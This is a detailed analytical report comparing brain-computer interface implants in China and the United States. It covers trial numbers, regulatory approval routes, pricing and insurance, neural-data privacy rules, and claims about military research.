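| Neuralink | Early feasibility | 21 | January 2026 |
| Synchron | Early feasibility | 6 in COMMAND | 2024 |
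| Paradromics | Early feasibility | Not given | October 2026 |

Sources differ on how many Beinao-1 devices have been implanted. Wang reported nearly 30 in June 2026, and Chen and colleagues give 30. But in July, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026) quoted the neurosurgeon Zhao Jizong as giving a total of 16. Zhao is also one of Chen's co-authors, so the two figures probably refer to different groups. The 16 may include only patients in the registered trial. According to People's Daily, the trial's first operation took place by early April, so reaching 16 of the planned 36 patients by July would be plausible. NeuCyber aims to finish enrolling in 2026 and apply for approval in 2027.

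StairMed has grown fastest, from three patients in 2025 to 42 long-term implants by November 2026, according to Huxiu. Its device went from 64 channels to 256 during that period, so the results from all 42 cannot simply be combined. Chen and colleagues explain that most Chinese teams with penetrating implants were still in investigator-initiated studies in mid-2026 because the regulator wants long-term data that the teams don't yet have.

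The American companies have moved more slowly towards approval. Paradromics, which competes with Neuralink, writes that Neuralink has not settled the design of its pivotal study and will not apply for approval before 2027. Neuralink has added two smaller studies, one for robotic arms and one for speech. Synchron followed COMMAND with another early feasibility study, INTENT.

### Fifty trials or fifty patients?

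Phoenix Peng told TechCrunch that China had completed more than 50 trials of flexible implants by mid-2025. Paradromics has since repeated the number as "more than 50 BCI trials".

If a trial means a separate study, this is almost certainly wrong. Of the 134 studies that Chen and colleagues found in the Chinese registry, 106 required no surgery, 23 involved systems that adjust stimulation to the patient's signals, four used penetrating electrodes, and one used electrodes in a blood vessel. The researchers also found 26 investigator-initiated studies of all kinds. Even if all 26 and the five implant studies from the registry had tested flexible implants and finished a year before the count, the total would be only 31. The researchers may have missed some unpublished studies, but probably fewer than 20.

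Peng's 50 trials were probably 50 people, most or all of them NeuroXess's own patients. The likely explanation is the Chinese counting word 例, which counts cases. In October 2026 NeuroXess announced 65例临床试验, which means 65 patients but which translators often render as "65 clinical trials". NeuroXess had claimed more than 50 such cases in 2025, and Peng appears to have been its chief executive at the start of that year.

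Many of those people probably had an array on their brain for only minutes or days. Chen and colleagues' list of representative studies includes two from NeuroXess, with one patient each. The company's engineers would have learned a lot from fifty short recordings about placing the film and reading its signals, but very little about how a permanent implant behaves.

### Plenty of patients, but few who qualify

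China can recruit trial participants quickly. Hospitals in Neuracle's NEO trial implanted devices in 32 people in about seven months, while Neuralink took two years to reach 21. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found only 67 people worldwide with BCI implants in trials between 1998 and 2023, about twice as many as in the NEO trial alone. Patients with severe neck injuries tend to seek out a few famous public hospitals, which makes them easier to find. Lower hospital and staff costs presumably help too, as does NEO's operation being simpler than Neuralink's.

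The supply of suitable patients is still small, and city governments can't increase it by opening more BCI office parks. Huxiu reports that Tiantan Hospital in Beijing had assessed more than 1,600 people by the end of 2025 and found about a tenth of them eligible. At the Second Hospital of Hebei Medical University, more than 2,000 people applied and one was chosen. The leading hospitals also lack ethics committee time, senior doctors to run studies and staff to check the data. Companies have started to look in provincial capitals and smaller cities such as Zhoukou and Langfang, although much of the work there uses headsets rather than implants.

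Fast recruitment would be more useful if the results were easier to check. The NEO figures came out at a meeting of the hospitals that ran the trial, and most of NeuroXess's figures have come from the company. Dohle, Swanson and colleagues found in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* that implant studies lack standard measures that are meaningful to patients. Neuracle did better than most by using the ARAT, which rehabilitation doctors already know. If NeuroXess also reports ARAT scores for both hands, with its system on and off, doctors will be able to compare the two implants directly.

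## Winning approval and getting the implant paid for

When its registered trial ends, NeuroXess will have to persuade the NMPA, China's medical-device regulator, that the Triple-F system is safe and useful enough to sell. It will also need hospitals to buy the system and someone to pay for it. Neuracle won approval for NEO in March 2026, but Chinese public health insurance still doesn't cover it, and a patient in Shanghai could owe more than 200,000 yuan even with extra insurance.

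### What counts as a brain-computer interface

IT之家 reports that on 30 June 2026 the NMPA published guidelines that put every implanted BCI in Class III, China's highest-risk category of medical device. Class III also includes pacemakers and artificial heart valves.

According to 第一财经's *脑机接口临床准入门槛提高，划清“消费”与“医疗”界限* (2026), the guidelines also define a BCI medical device as one that measures signals from the central nervous system and decodes them in real time. It must also let the patient and an external device interact in both directions, or provide closed-loop feedback, to improve, repair or replace a function of the nervous system. Products for entertainment, everyday assistance or enhancing healthy people fall outside the definition. Companies can sell them without the NMPA's approval but can't claim any medical benefit.

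The Class III rule changed little for NeuroXess, because NEO had already been approved as a Class III device in March. Chen Yuan, NeuroXess's clinical director, told 第一财经 that the high standard would steer resources towards leading companies that already had clinical data. NeuroXess is one of them, so it had good reason to welcome the rule. The guidelines will affect headset makers more, since they must now choose between seeking approval and dropping their medical claims.

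A second set of guidelines covers product names. The Triple-F and NEO have almost the same official name, which should help hospitals and insurers fit NeuroXess's device into arrangements they have already made for NEO. It will also help them compare prices.

The NMPA has also been writing technical standards. A standard for BCI terminology took effect in January 2026, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025). *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard* (Du and Li, 2026) describes another, which covers how companies collect, label and store the brain recordings they use with AI. That standard takes effect in September 2027, possibly before NeuroXess applies for approval.

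### The green channel

Few products qualify for the special review for innovative devices, or "green channel". Platt writes that the applicant needs a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism and has to show that its main working principle is new to China. Under an NMPA notice from July 2025, the device should also be internationally leading and have significant clinical value.

A company admitted to the green channel can consult the reviewers while it is still developing the device, and its tests and application move ahead of others in the queue. This mostly reduces waiting, and the company still has to prove that its device is safe and effective. Li Xiaojian, a professor who founded a BCI company, told Qi that the channel "bypasses routine evaluation procedures" for Class III devices, which is misleading.

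The NMPA admitted 104 innovative devices to special review in 2025, according to Cisema's *China NMPA Clears 104 Innovative Medical Devices for Special Review in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it approved 1,595 Class III devices, only 42 of them in the innovative category, according to 钛媒体's *上半年中国批准上市创新医疗器械42个，包括多个“全球首款”*. Those 42 included NEO and a biodegradable plug for a hole in the heart.

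The green channel therefore benefits new devices in general, and its current rules date from 2018, long before the national BCI plan. But in its July 2025 notice, the NMPA connected the channel to industrial policy by promising to help high-end devices named in national industrial plans reach the market faster, and to work with other departments on support for BCI devices.

Reports of when NeuroXess entered the special review range from late June to 21 July 2026. Both dates can be right, because the NMPA's evaluation centre first publishes the names of the devices it intends to admit, then allows at least ten working days for objections. On 21 July, 科创板日报 reported NeuroXess's announcement that the Triple-F had passed this stage. The centre must therefore have published its notice by about 7 July, and quite plausibly in late June, which places NeuroXess's selection around the time its registered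 trial began.

NeuroXess calls the Triple-F the first flexible subdural BCI in the green channel. It needs the qualifiers "flexible" and "subdural" because other implants entered earlier. Eight months before, Wallstreetcn's *Domestic brain-computer interface products have entered the approval "green channel"* (2025) had called StairMed's implant the first invasive one. Since NEO had entered in 2024, that description is accurate only if "invasive" means that the electrodes go into the brain tissue.

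### How long a review takes

Devices approved through the special review in 2024 took an average of 180 days, roughly half the usual time, according to Platt. That period presumably starts when a company files its finished application. It can't have started for NeuroXess, whose device was still in its trial on 20 November, according to Nexithon Technologies.

NEO's review may have been much faster than average. The NMPA approved the implant 99 days after the trial hospitals met to discuss the results on 4 December 2025, and Neuracle may not have filed until after that meeting.

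NeuroXess has promised wide medical use by late October 2028. If its review takes 180 days and the first sale follows four months later, as NEO's did, NeuroXess could file at the end of 2027, almost 18 months after its trial began, and treat its first paying patient just in time. To reach wide use by the deadline, it needs to file well before then. Peng Lei, who now runs the ultrasound company Gestala, told 第一财经 that he expects Gestala's first Class III approval in the first half of 2028. If both companies keep to their schedules, they could reach the market within months of each other.

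### What the NMPA approved in March

The NMPA approved NEO on 13 March 2026 as a complete kit, which Huld lists as an implant, electrodes, a transceiver, an air-powered glove, disposable surgical tools and three pieces of software. The kit is approved only to help people grasp objects with the glove, so Neuracle can't market it as a way to control a computer cursor. Although NeuroXess's patients have controlled video games and wheelchairs, its first approval would probably be just as narrow, because its trial is also about hand function.

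Patients must be between 18 and 60, although the trial accepted people up to 65. They must have a spinal cord injury between the second and sixth vertebrae of the neck, graded A, B or C on a standard scale, and still have some movement in the upper arm. Grade A means no feeling or movement at the lowest end of the spinal cord. Grade B means some feeling but no movement below the injury, and grade C means some movement, most of it too weak to be useful.

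How much NEO's glove can help depends heavily on the height of the spinal injury. A complete injury at the second vertebra leaves a person unable to move the arms or breathe unaided, so the glove would not help. Someone with a complete injury at the fifth or sixth vertebra can often bend the elbow but not close the hand, and is close to the ideal user.

### In what sense it was a world first

Whether NEO is first depends on what counts as a BCI. NeuroPace has sold its RNS System in the United States since 2013. The implant detects seizures and treats them with electrical pulses. Paradromics calls this neuromodulation because the implant uses its recordings to treat the brain rather than to work out what the patient wants to do.

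That distinction is reasonable, but the Chinese usage is broader. The NMPA's definition allows for closed-loop feedback, and Chen and colleagues counted 23 studies of self-adjusting stimulators as Chinese BCI trials. By a similar standard, the RNS System was first by more than 12 years. But the NMPA's definition also mentions an external device, which the RNS System doesn't need to respond to a seizure.

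Precision Neuroscience also has a claim, because its Layer 7 film won FDA clearance in April 2025, 11 months before NEO's approval, and has far more electrodes. But the film is cleared for short-term use, not as a product for controlling a computer at home.

In October 2026, the NMPA approved another implant, which stimulates the brainstem directly so that children born without a working auditory nerve can hear. 科技日报's *中国首个植入式听觉神经接口产品正式获批* (2026) describes it as an invasive BCI. The FDA approved an implant of this type in 2000, so if such devices count as invasive BCIs, NEO was not the first to be approved and came about 25 years later.

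NEO appears to be the first implant that decodes intended movement to control an external device and has regulatory approval for long-term use outside a trial. This is a narrower claim than "the world's first BCI". Nobody in the United States can yet buy an implant that does the same.

### The American routes

The FDA has no special route for BCIs. Companies use the same ones as the makers of other devices:

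| Route | What the company has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigational device exemption | A study is safe enough to start | Neuralink, Paradromics |
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Precision's Layer 7 |
| De novo | A new kind of device has low or moderate risk | IpsiHand, a headset for stroke rehabilitation |
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective, usually based on clinical trials | NeuroPace's RNS System |

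Precision could use the 510(k) route because surgeons already placed similar electrodes on the brain for short periods. A permanent implant for controlling a computer has no equivalent on the market, so it will almost certainly need premarket approval.

News reports often use "FDA approval" for something much smaller than approval of an implant. HospiMedica's *FDA Approval Clears Path for BCI Integration with Personal Computing Devices* (2026) is about the laptops, tablets and phones that people can use with Paradromics' implant, which is still experimental. The FDA agreed that the company could add new computing devices without asking permission each time.

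The closest American counterpart to the green channel is the Breakthrough Devices programme. It offers companies frequent meetings, senior reviewers and priority review, but they still have to meet the usual standard of evidence. Neuralink has breakthrough status for restoring speech and for restoring vision. In April 2026 the German company CorTec received it for an implant that records from and stimulates the brain to help stroke patients recover movement.

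Platt puts the best average American review time at just over 300 days, compared with 180 in China. The two averages cover different devices, so the comparison is rough. Even if it is accurate, a gap of about four months can't explain why NEO is on sale while Neuralink has yet to apply for approval.

### Looser rules or earlier preparation?

The Financial Times attributed China's pace partly to looser rules. Platt and Paradromics argue that the pace owes more to Chinese agencies doing their administrative work before a product was ready. Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different stages.

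Some of the best support for the first explanation comes from the Chinese industry itself. Li told Qi that American projects move more slowly but "prioritize verified clinical outcomes backed by robust clinical data". The main trial of the RNS System is an example of what the FDA has asked for in the past. It had 191 participants, and some had the stimulation switched off for the first few months so that doctors could compare the two groups. NEO's registered trial had 32 participants and no control group. The FDA might accept a smaller trial for a BCI, since far fewer people could take part, but probably not one with as little follow-up as NEO's.

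The NMPA does not always move so quickly. The hearing implant's registered trial began in 2022 and finished surgery and follow-up in 2024, and the NMPA approved the device in October 2026. That took about four years, compared with ten months for NEO. The reported success rate of 96.67 per cent matches 29 successes in 30 patients, so the trial may have been as small as NEO's. But its main result came 12 months after doctors switched the implants on, while NEO's patients had used theirs for an average of about five months.

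If the NMPA had wanted 12 months of data from every NEO patient, Neuracle probably could not have applied before the autumn of 2026. Accepting a shorter follow-up saved most of a year, more than the six months or so that the green channel usually saves. It also means the first paying patients are helping to show how NEO performs over several years.

This may still have been a sensible decision, because NEO's electrodes stay outside the dura and its intended users have few alternatives. The same leniency would be harder to defend for Triple-F, which is more invasive.

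Preparation did help. NEO was in the special review before its registered trial began in May 2025, so Neuracle could ask the reviewers about the trial before running it. NeuroXess entered the review at about the time its trial started and has had less opportunity to consult them beforehand. The clearest examples of preparation, though, concern the period after approval, when hospitals had to work out how to charge for the device.

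### A price and a code

Chinese hospitals charge separately for a procedure and for the device they implant. The NHSA, which runs public health insurance, defines the procedures hospitals can charge for, and provinces set the prices. In March 2025 the NHSA created three categories of BCI procedure, for implanting a device, removing one and fitting one that needs no surgery.

The NHSA did this 17 months after surgeons implanted the first NEO, when the device was already in the special review. Platt writes that it happened a year before NEO existed, and Paradromics says it happened before any device existed, but both are wrong. The NHSA was preparing for a product it expected. That was still good planning, because a hospital can struggle to charge at all for a new operation that has no official category.

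Provinces then began to set prices. Hubei, in central China, chose 6,552 yuan for implanting a BCI and 3,139 yuan for removing one. The first figure matches the roughly $900 that Paradromics gives for the procedure. Public hospitals cannot mark up the device, so the implantation fee is most of what they earn from the implantation itself, although they can also charge for anaesthesia, scans and a bed.

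That is a low fee for a team of neurosurgeons. NEO's operation takes just over an hour, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026), while the Triple-F also needs surgery on the neck and chest. If hospitals receive the same fee for both, they will have a financial reason to prefer NEO.

An official price also doesn't mean that anyone pays it. Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, performed the first operation under the new pricing system in December 2025. Research grants covered the whole cost, Paradromics reports.

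The NHSA gave NEO a code within 48 hours of the NMPA's approval. Insurers need the code to identify the device in the insurance system and process a claim, but it does not oblige them to pay.

Several accounts blur this difference. Platt refers to a "reimbursement billing code" and suggests that Chinese patients may get a "covered device almost as soon as it is cleared". Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* describes BCIs as having entered "reimbursable medical practice". Paradromics, a competitor, correctly states that public insurance does not yet pay for NEO. Before it can, the health insurance authorities would have to add the device to their coverage list and decide what share to pay.

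The authorities have reason to be careful. More than 3.7 million people in China have a spinal cord injury, according to a survey cited by 第一财经. If only 1 per cent of them received an implant at 300,000 yuan each, the cost would be 11.1 billion yuan, or about 1.7 times what investors put into all Chinese BCI companies in the first half of 2026. The authorities would want to know how long the implant lasts and how much less care its users need, and they can't learn that from a trial in which participants used it for an average of five months.

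### One patient's bill

Paradromics puts the total cost of a NEO operation at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Some patients in Shanghai can recover part of this from 沪惠保 (Huhuibao), a supplementary policy that commercial insurers sell with the city government's backing. *Shanghai Hospital Performs World's First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device* (Jin, 2026) reports that the policy pays 30 per cent of eligible device costs, up to 150,000 yuan a year.

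Suppose the procedure costs the same as in Hubei and the rest of the bill is all for eligible devices. In yuan, rounded to the nearest hundred, the patient's bill would be:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Procedure fee | 6,600 | 6,600 |
| Device costs | 293,400 | 493,400 |
| Insurance pays 30% of device costs | 88,000 | 148,000 |
| Patient pays | 212,000 | 352,000 |

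Disposable income in Shanghai averaged about 88,000 yuan per person in 2024, so the patient would owe two and a half to four years of average income. Many people with tetraplegia earn much less than that because they cannot work.

The insurance limit hardly matters at these prices, since a patient would reach it only with 500,000 yuan of eligible costs. Which costs are eligible matters more, because the policy covers implant "consumables", which might not include the glove or the equipment worn outside the body. If a fifth of the device costs were not eligible, the patient's share of the higher bill would rise to about 382,000 yuan.

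A patient from another province would usually be worse off, because the policy is for people enrolled in Shanghai's public insurance. Someone in Nanchang, near NeuroXess's future factory, would have to pay the whole bill unless a local scheme helped. The bill would equal 7 to 12 years of income at the national average of about 41,000 yuan a year.

None of this includes months of training, travel to the hospital or an eventual replacement. Neuracle told China Daily in March that it would try to cut manufacturing costs so that patients could afford the device. Each 100,000 yuan off the price would save an insured patient 70,000 yuan.

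### The first commercial patients

Surgeons at Huashan Hospital implanted the first commercially sold NEO on 13 July 2026. The patient had lost the ability to grasp objects after a car accident ten years earlier, and further rehabilitation and medication had not helped. Tests during the operation showed a good signal. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that the four months since approval were spent manufacturing the device, getting it into hospitals, screening patients and arranging the commercial insurance.

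Neither Neuracle nor the hospital appears to have said what this patient paid. The operation was "commercial" in the sense that it used an approved product outside a trial. The patient may not have paid full price, because a hospital, charity or company could have helped pay.

Sales since then have been small. At the highest reported price for the whole operation, the 13 implants in Neuracle's updated prospectus would bring in at most 6.5 million yuan, compared with the company's revenue of 46 million yuan in the first half of the year. Hospitals have made about 70 further expressions of interest, but each hospital still has to find a patient who meets the medical criteria and can pay.

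Low sales in the first months don't mean the product has failed, since surgeons need training and many patients will want to see how the first users get on. Shanghai's insurance officials plan to collect data from these early cases before revising their payment rules. But if few people can afford the implant without public insurance, that data will build up slowly.

### Medicare and RAPID

The order is different in the United States, where the FDA first decides whether a company can sell a device and insurers then decide whether to pay for it. The most important insurer is Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and many people with long-term disabilities. Paradromics reports that a national coverage decision for a novel device takes about five years. It also cites a study in which only 44 per cent of 64 new technologies that the FDA authorised between 2016 and 2019 had gained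 any Medicare coverage.

In April 2026 the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare announced a plan called RAPID to shorten this delay. Medicare would publish a proposed coverage decision on the day the FDA authorises a qualifying breakthrough device, and coverage could then start within about two months. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5343, would give breakthrough devices four years of automatic coverage, but it has not become law.

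The American agencies had been working on the delay for years before RAPID. In 2024 Medicare introduced a scheme that aimed to settle coverage for a few breakthrough devices a year within six months of authorisation. Platt nevertheless presents RAPID, announced a month after NEO's approval, as a late reaction to a problem that China had anticipated. Paradromics supports RAPID and the bill, and would benefit from both if its own implant won approval.

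RAPID can't help any BCI patient until a company has an implant that the FDA will authorise, and no American company is close. Medicare could also propose to refuse coverage, or to limit it to patients in follow-up studies. But if the plan works as announced, the first Americans to receive an approved implant could have public insurance for it within two months, while NEO's Chinese patients have already waited almost nine months.

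## Protecting brain data and limiting military use

Daily use of a brain implant produces hours of brain recordings and a log of everything the user did with the device. Chinese and American laws cover parts of this data, but neither country has a complete set of rules for it. Both countries also have a military interest in BCIs. The public record of American research is fairly detailed, but Western governments have not published evidence for much of what they say about Chinese research.

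### What the recordings reveal

An array over the hand area of the motor cortex records activity related to hand movement. A company that has calibrated a decoder on one patient can tell when he tried to squeeze or to push to the right. It can't use the same recording to find out how he would vote, because the array covers only a few square centimetres of brain and nobody has the labelled examples needed to train a decoder for political opinions. The Council of the European Union (2024) adds that brain activity varies from person to person, and that a full understanding of the brain may be decades away.

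A neurologist could learn some private information about a patient's health from brain data collected to move a cursor. Drowsiness and medication alter the signals, and a seizure shows up clearly in recordings from the brain's surface.

Speech implants come closer to private thought. Most decode words the user is deliberately trying to say, but in 2025 a Stanford-led team reported that it could also decode sentences people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up some of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to communicate anything. The team also tested a safeguard in which the decoder started only after the user imagined an unusual password. The participants had electrodes that penetrate the brain, and NeuroXess has not shown anything similar with its surface arrays. Much thinking also doesn't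 take the form of words.

For now, the most revealing data is probably the decoder's output. A log of cursor use can include a patient's messages, searches and purchases. Casey, the American home user with ALS, has communicated nearly two million words through his implant. Anyone who stole a file of those words could read it without decoding brain signals.

### From the implant to the company's server

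At two bytes per measurement, a 256-channel implant produces about 3.7 gigabytes in a two-hour session, or 1.3 terabytes in a year of daily sessions. The company has to decide how much of this to keep. A cursor decoder needs only features computed from the raw voltages, and these take up about a fiftieth of the space. Deleting the raw voltages would limit what anyone could extract from them later. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural-data law, raised this concern about stored recordings in The Colorado Sun (2025), asking "what can you read from it five years from now". But engineers want to keep the raw voltages to train better decoders.

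Patients' main chance to object to how their data is used comes before surgery. Platt writes that one signature typically covers treatment, research and commercial uses such as training AI, and suggests asking for consent to each separately and letting patients change their minds later. When one signature covers everything, a paralysed person who badly wants the implant is unlikely to turn it down over a clause about AI training. NeuroXess does not appear to have published its consent terms, including those for the data it collects at SimLife.

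Recordings may also be shared well beyond the company. Wang (2026) reports in *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation* that China began preparing a national BCI data centre in Shanghai on 5 December 2026. The centre will pool recordings from hospitals and laboratories and train large models on them. The iBrain alliance, led by Huashan Hospital, already lets 19 hospitals share data. Li Chengyu, chief scientist at the laboratory in charge of the new centre, said its tasks include clarifying who owns the data and setting up an ethics framework. Patients who have already consented are very unlikely to have agreed to this use of their recordings.

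Removing names from the recordings would not protect these patients very well. Only about 120 people in China have had a BCI implant for more than a month, according to a Shanghai science commission figure in Wang's article. NeuroXess has published the age, city and injured vertebra of two of its patients, which is probably enough for an acquaintance to recognise them. Mass General Research Institute's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* (2026) describes a paper that lists gaps in current protection, including overreliance on de-identification, unclear ownership and consent forms that mix different uses.

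Implanted devices can also collect data about people near the patient. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* warns that some devices may record sound or video in public places. A speech system with a microphone could record what a visitor says to the patient.

If a patient withdraws his consent, the company can stop copying his recordings to its server and leave the decoder running. He can't refuse all processing and still use the implant, because it only works when software reads his signals. Deleting his files won't remove what a model has already learned from them. An off switch, one of the safeguards in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Top of Mind Data Protection Recommendations for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, helps someone who wants an hour of privacy, but a person who relies on an implant to speak can't speak while it is off.

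Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* cites the US Government Accountability Office's point that giving patients more control over their brain data might limit developers' ability to improve their decoders. In a 2020 survey that *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology* cites, 58 per cent of BCI researchers thought patients should be able to get their raw data at the end of a study, but most also wanted safeguards against patients selling it or giving it away.

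### The rules in China

China's main privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, has been in force since November 2021 and classes health and biometric information as sensitive. To use such information, a company needs a specific purpose, a real need and the person's separate consent. People can withdraw that consent, and the company can't then refuse them service unless the service requires the information. The law doesn't mention brain recordings, but a hospital patient's recordings almost certainly count as health information. The legal researcher Chen Tinglang (2026) also treats BCI data as sensitive personal information, and proposes "dynamic" consent that would keep patients involved after they first sign.

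The law offers less protection from the state. Government bodies can use personal information without consent when they need it for their legal duties, and China has broad national security laws.

Several rules restrict sending data abroad. Under 2024 regulations, a company that exports sensitive information on 10,000 or more people in a year needs a government security assessment, while smaller exporters can usually use a standard contract or certification. Stricter health rules from 2018 call for medical data to stay on servers in China and for a security review before any of it leaves. China's tight controls on human genetic resources cover genetic material and the data derived from it, so they probably don't apply to brain recordings, but they would apply if a trial also sequenced its patients' DNA.

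The most specific document is the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024). The commission answers to a Communist Party body, and its guidelines are not binding. They classify neural data as private because it can reflect a person's mental state, health and personality. Under the guidelines, an ethics committee should approve what data researchers collect and who can see it, and participants should give written consent and be free to withdraw at any stage. Researchers have to ask for consent again if they find new risks.

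Those guidelines leave important gaps for someone who depends on an implant. Participants can withdraw unconditionally, but doctors decide after the study whether to remove the implant. The guidelines don't require a company to keep the device working for a patient who withdraws or to get separate consent before training AI on the patient's data. They are also written for research, so they may offer little protection to a patient who buys an approved implant such as NEO.

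### Is it true that China has no neural-data rules?

In September 2026, staff at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created, wrote in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* that China has "no neural-data-specific privacy or security regulations to slow them down".

The first half is defensible if "regulations" means binding rules written only for neural data. The ethics guidelines are about neural data but voluntary. The NMPA's new standard for brain recordings used with AI won't take effect until September 2027. TechNode's *China issues first AI-plus-brain-computer interface medical-device standard* (2026) gives its number as YY/T 2029–2026, and the "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory. The standard covers storage and access, but Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer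 interfaces* (2026) describes its purpose as ensuring good-quality data.

More rules may follow. In November the industry ministry set up a BCI standards group with teams for data and for safety governance, according to Zhang (2026), in *China sets up BCI standardization working group amid commercialization push*. Wang (2026), in *The legal theoretical foundation and regulatory framework for neurodata protection*, describes Chinese legal scholars as split over whether to rely on existing law, amend it or create new rights.

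China's general privacy law already covers a patient's brain recordings, so the second half of the claim, that no such rules slow China down, is misleading. How strictly officials enforce that law against BCI companies matters more than whether it specifically mentions neural data, but there is little public evidence about enforcement. The United States has no federal law specific to neural data either. The commission's paper also recommends making it easier for American researchers to share neural data to train AI models, which is much the same goal as the Shanghai data centre's.

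### The rules in the United States

The US federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It protects a brain recording in a hospital's files, but may not protect the same recording once the patient's computer sends it directly to the implant's maker. Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that most data from consumer headsets falls outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its users, but this protects them less than a specific privacy law would.

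Some US states have started passing their own laws to protect brain data. Pluribus News counted five by July 2026, and Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*.

| State | Enacted | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Adds neural data to the sensitive data in its privacy law |
| California | 2024 | Does the same in its consumer privacy law |
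| Montana | 2025 | Extends its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Requires express consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary |
| Vermont | 2026 | Recognises a list of neurological rights |
| Delaware | 2026 | Adds neural data to its sensitive data from January 2027 |

Montana's consent rules are the most detailed, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), and cover collection, marketing and research separately, which is close to the unbundled consent Platt wants. The Vermont Legislature's *H.814* (2026), which became Act 101 in May, recognises a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology. That right could be important for someone with an implant.

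Most of these laws protect headset users better than implant patients. State privacy laws commonly exempt records that HIPAA covers and data from regulated medical research. Every American with a BCI implant for controlling a computer is in a study. A patient's data could therefore be exempt from state law because it comes from research, and outside HIPAA because a company holds it. The patient would then depend mainly on research ethics rules and the consent form.

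Congress has not filled this gap. Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would give the FTC a year to study possible rules for neural data but, as Platt points out, would not set any itself.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, including sales. For health data, the rule applies to transfers covering more than 10,000 people, nearly the same threshold as China's security assessment for sending data abroad. No implant company in either country has close to that many patients.

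### Headsets at work

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, argues for a right to "cognitive liberty", meaning control over one's own brain and mental experience. According to Platt, her main example of a threat to that liberty is the brainwave-monitoring caps worn by Chinese workers in factories, on trains and on building sites. The caps track fatigue and attention and report to employers, and in some cases to the state.

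Such devices also exist outside China. The Australian company SmartCap developed a fatigue-monitoring headband for mine workers and truck drivers. Slow brain rhythms change as a person gets drowsy, although a headset can't read a worker's opinions, and stopping a tired driver could save lives.

Ordinary errors in the readings could still harm workers. Suppose a headset catches 90 per cent of a driver's drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of his alert ones. If he is drowsy for 2 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 minutes it will correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false, which is tolerable if the driver is only told to take a break, but not if he is fined.

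Chinese policy encourages some of this monitoring. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, list surveillance among the uses that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2025 policy promotes, though this may refer more to workplace safety monitoring than to policing. Fujian province's BCI plan of August 2026 aims for systems that deal with emotion, cognition and fatigue as well as movement. But the national ethics guidelines call for strict regulation of BCIs in schools and workplaces. In 2019, after a public outcry, a primary school in Zhejiang province stopped using BrainCo headbands that scored pupils' attention.

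Medical implants pose a much smaller risk of mass surveillance than headsets, which an employer can quickly hand out to many workers. An implant requires brain surgery and a patient who cooperates with calibration. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* treats medical and non-medical uses as separate ethical problems, and links worries about eroding privacy to headsets for enhancing healthy people. Applying strict headset rules to implants could also hurt patients. *From technological closed-loop to human-machine trust* cites a warning that too much regulation may delay treatment for those who would benefit most.

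That is a good argument for separate rules, but a weaker one for trusting implant makers with the data. An implant records more clearly than a headset and runs for years, and its user can't take it off at the end of a shift. The few people who have one may therefore face a greater privacy risk than headset users.

### What is known about military research

The US military has been open about its interest in BCIs. DARPA wanted its $65 million in BCI grants to produce an interface that could both read signals from the brain and send signals into it. In 2019 it chose six more teams for its N3 programme, which aimed to give able-bodied service members an interface without surgery. DARPA named drone control and cyber defence as possible uses. The biotechnology commission now writes that BCIs could improve American soldiers' abilities and control swarms of drones.

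Current implants require brain surgery and would give a healthy soldier little advantage. Even Neuralink's fastest implant user is much slower than the former employee who presumably used an ordinary mouse, so a soldier with working hands would be slower with an implant.

Researchers in China also publish studies of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for healthy users. CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* places this work in the context of a 2017 national AI plan that aimed to merge human and machine intelligence. The ethics guidelines allow some development of non-medical BCIs for attention, sleep and memory, and they don't mention military research. But a study of healthy people isn't necessarily military, since researchers everywhere test headsets on students, who are easy to recruit.

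Claims about the Chinese military mostly come from American officials. Platt reports that the Pentagon says Chinese military researchers are studying brain interfaces to improve soldiers' cognition. The claim is plausible, since DARPA has funded comparable work, but it doesn't show that China has a usable system. Platt also mentions Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist who now runs a government-backed BCI institute in Shenzhen. A US court convicted him in 2021 of tax offences and of lying about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, but not of spying or military work.

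### The "brain-control" listing

The US Commerce Department's notice *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), effective 17 December 2021, listed China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes, stating that they use biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Platt gives a different date and different targets, writing that the Biden administration sanctioned four Chinese companies in 2023 over alleged brain-control weapons research.

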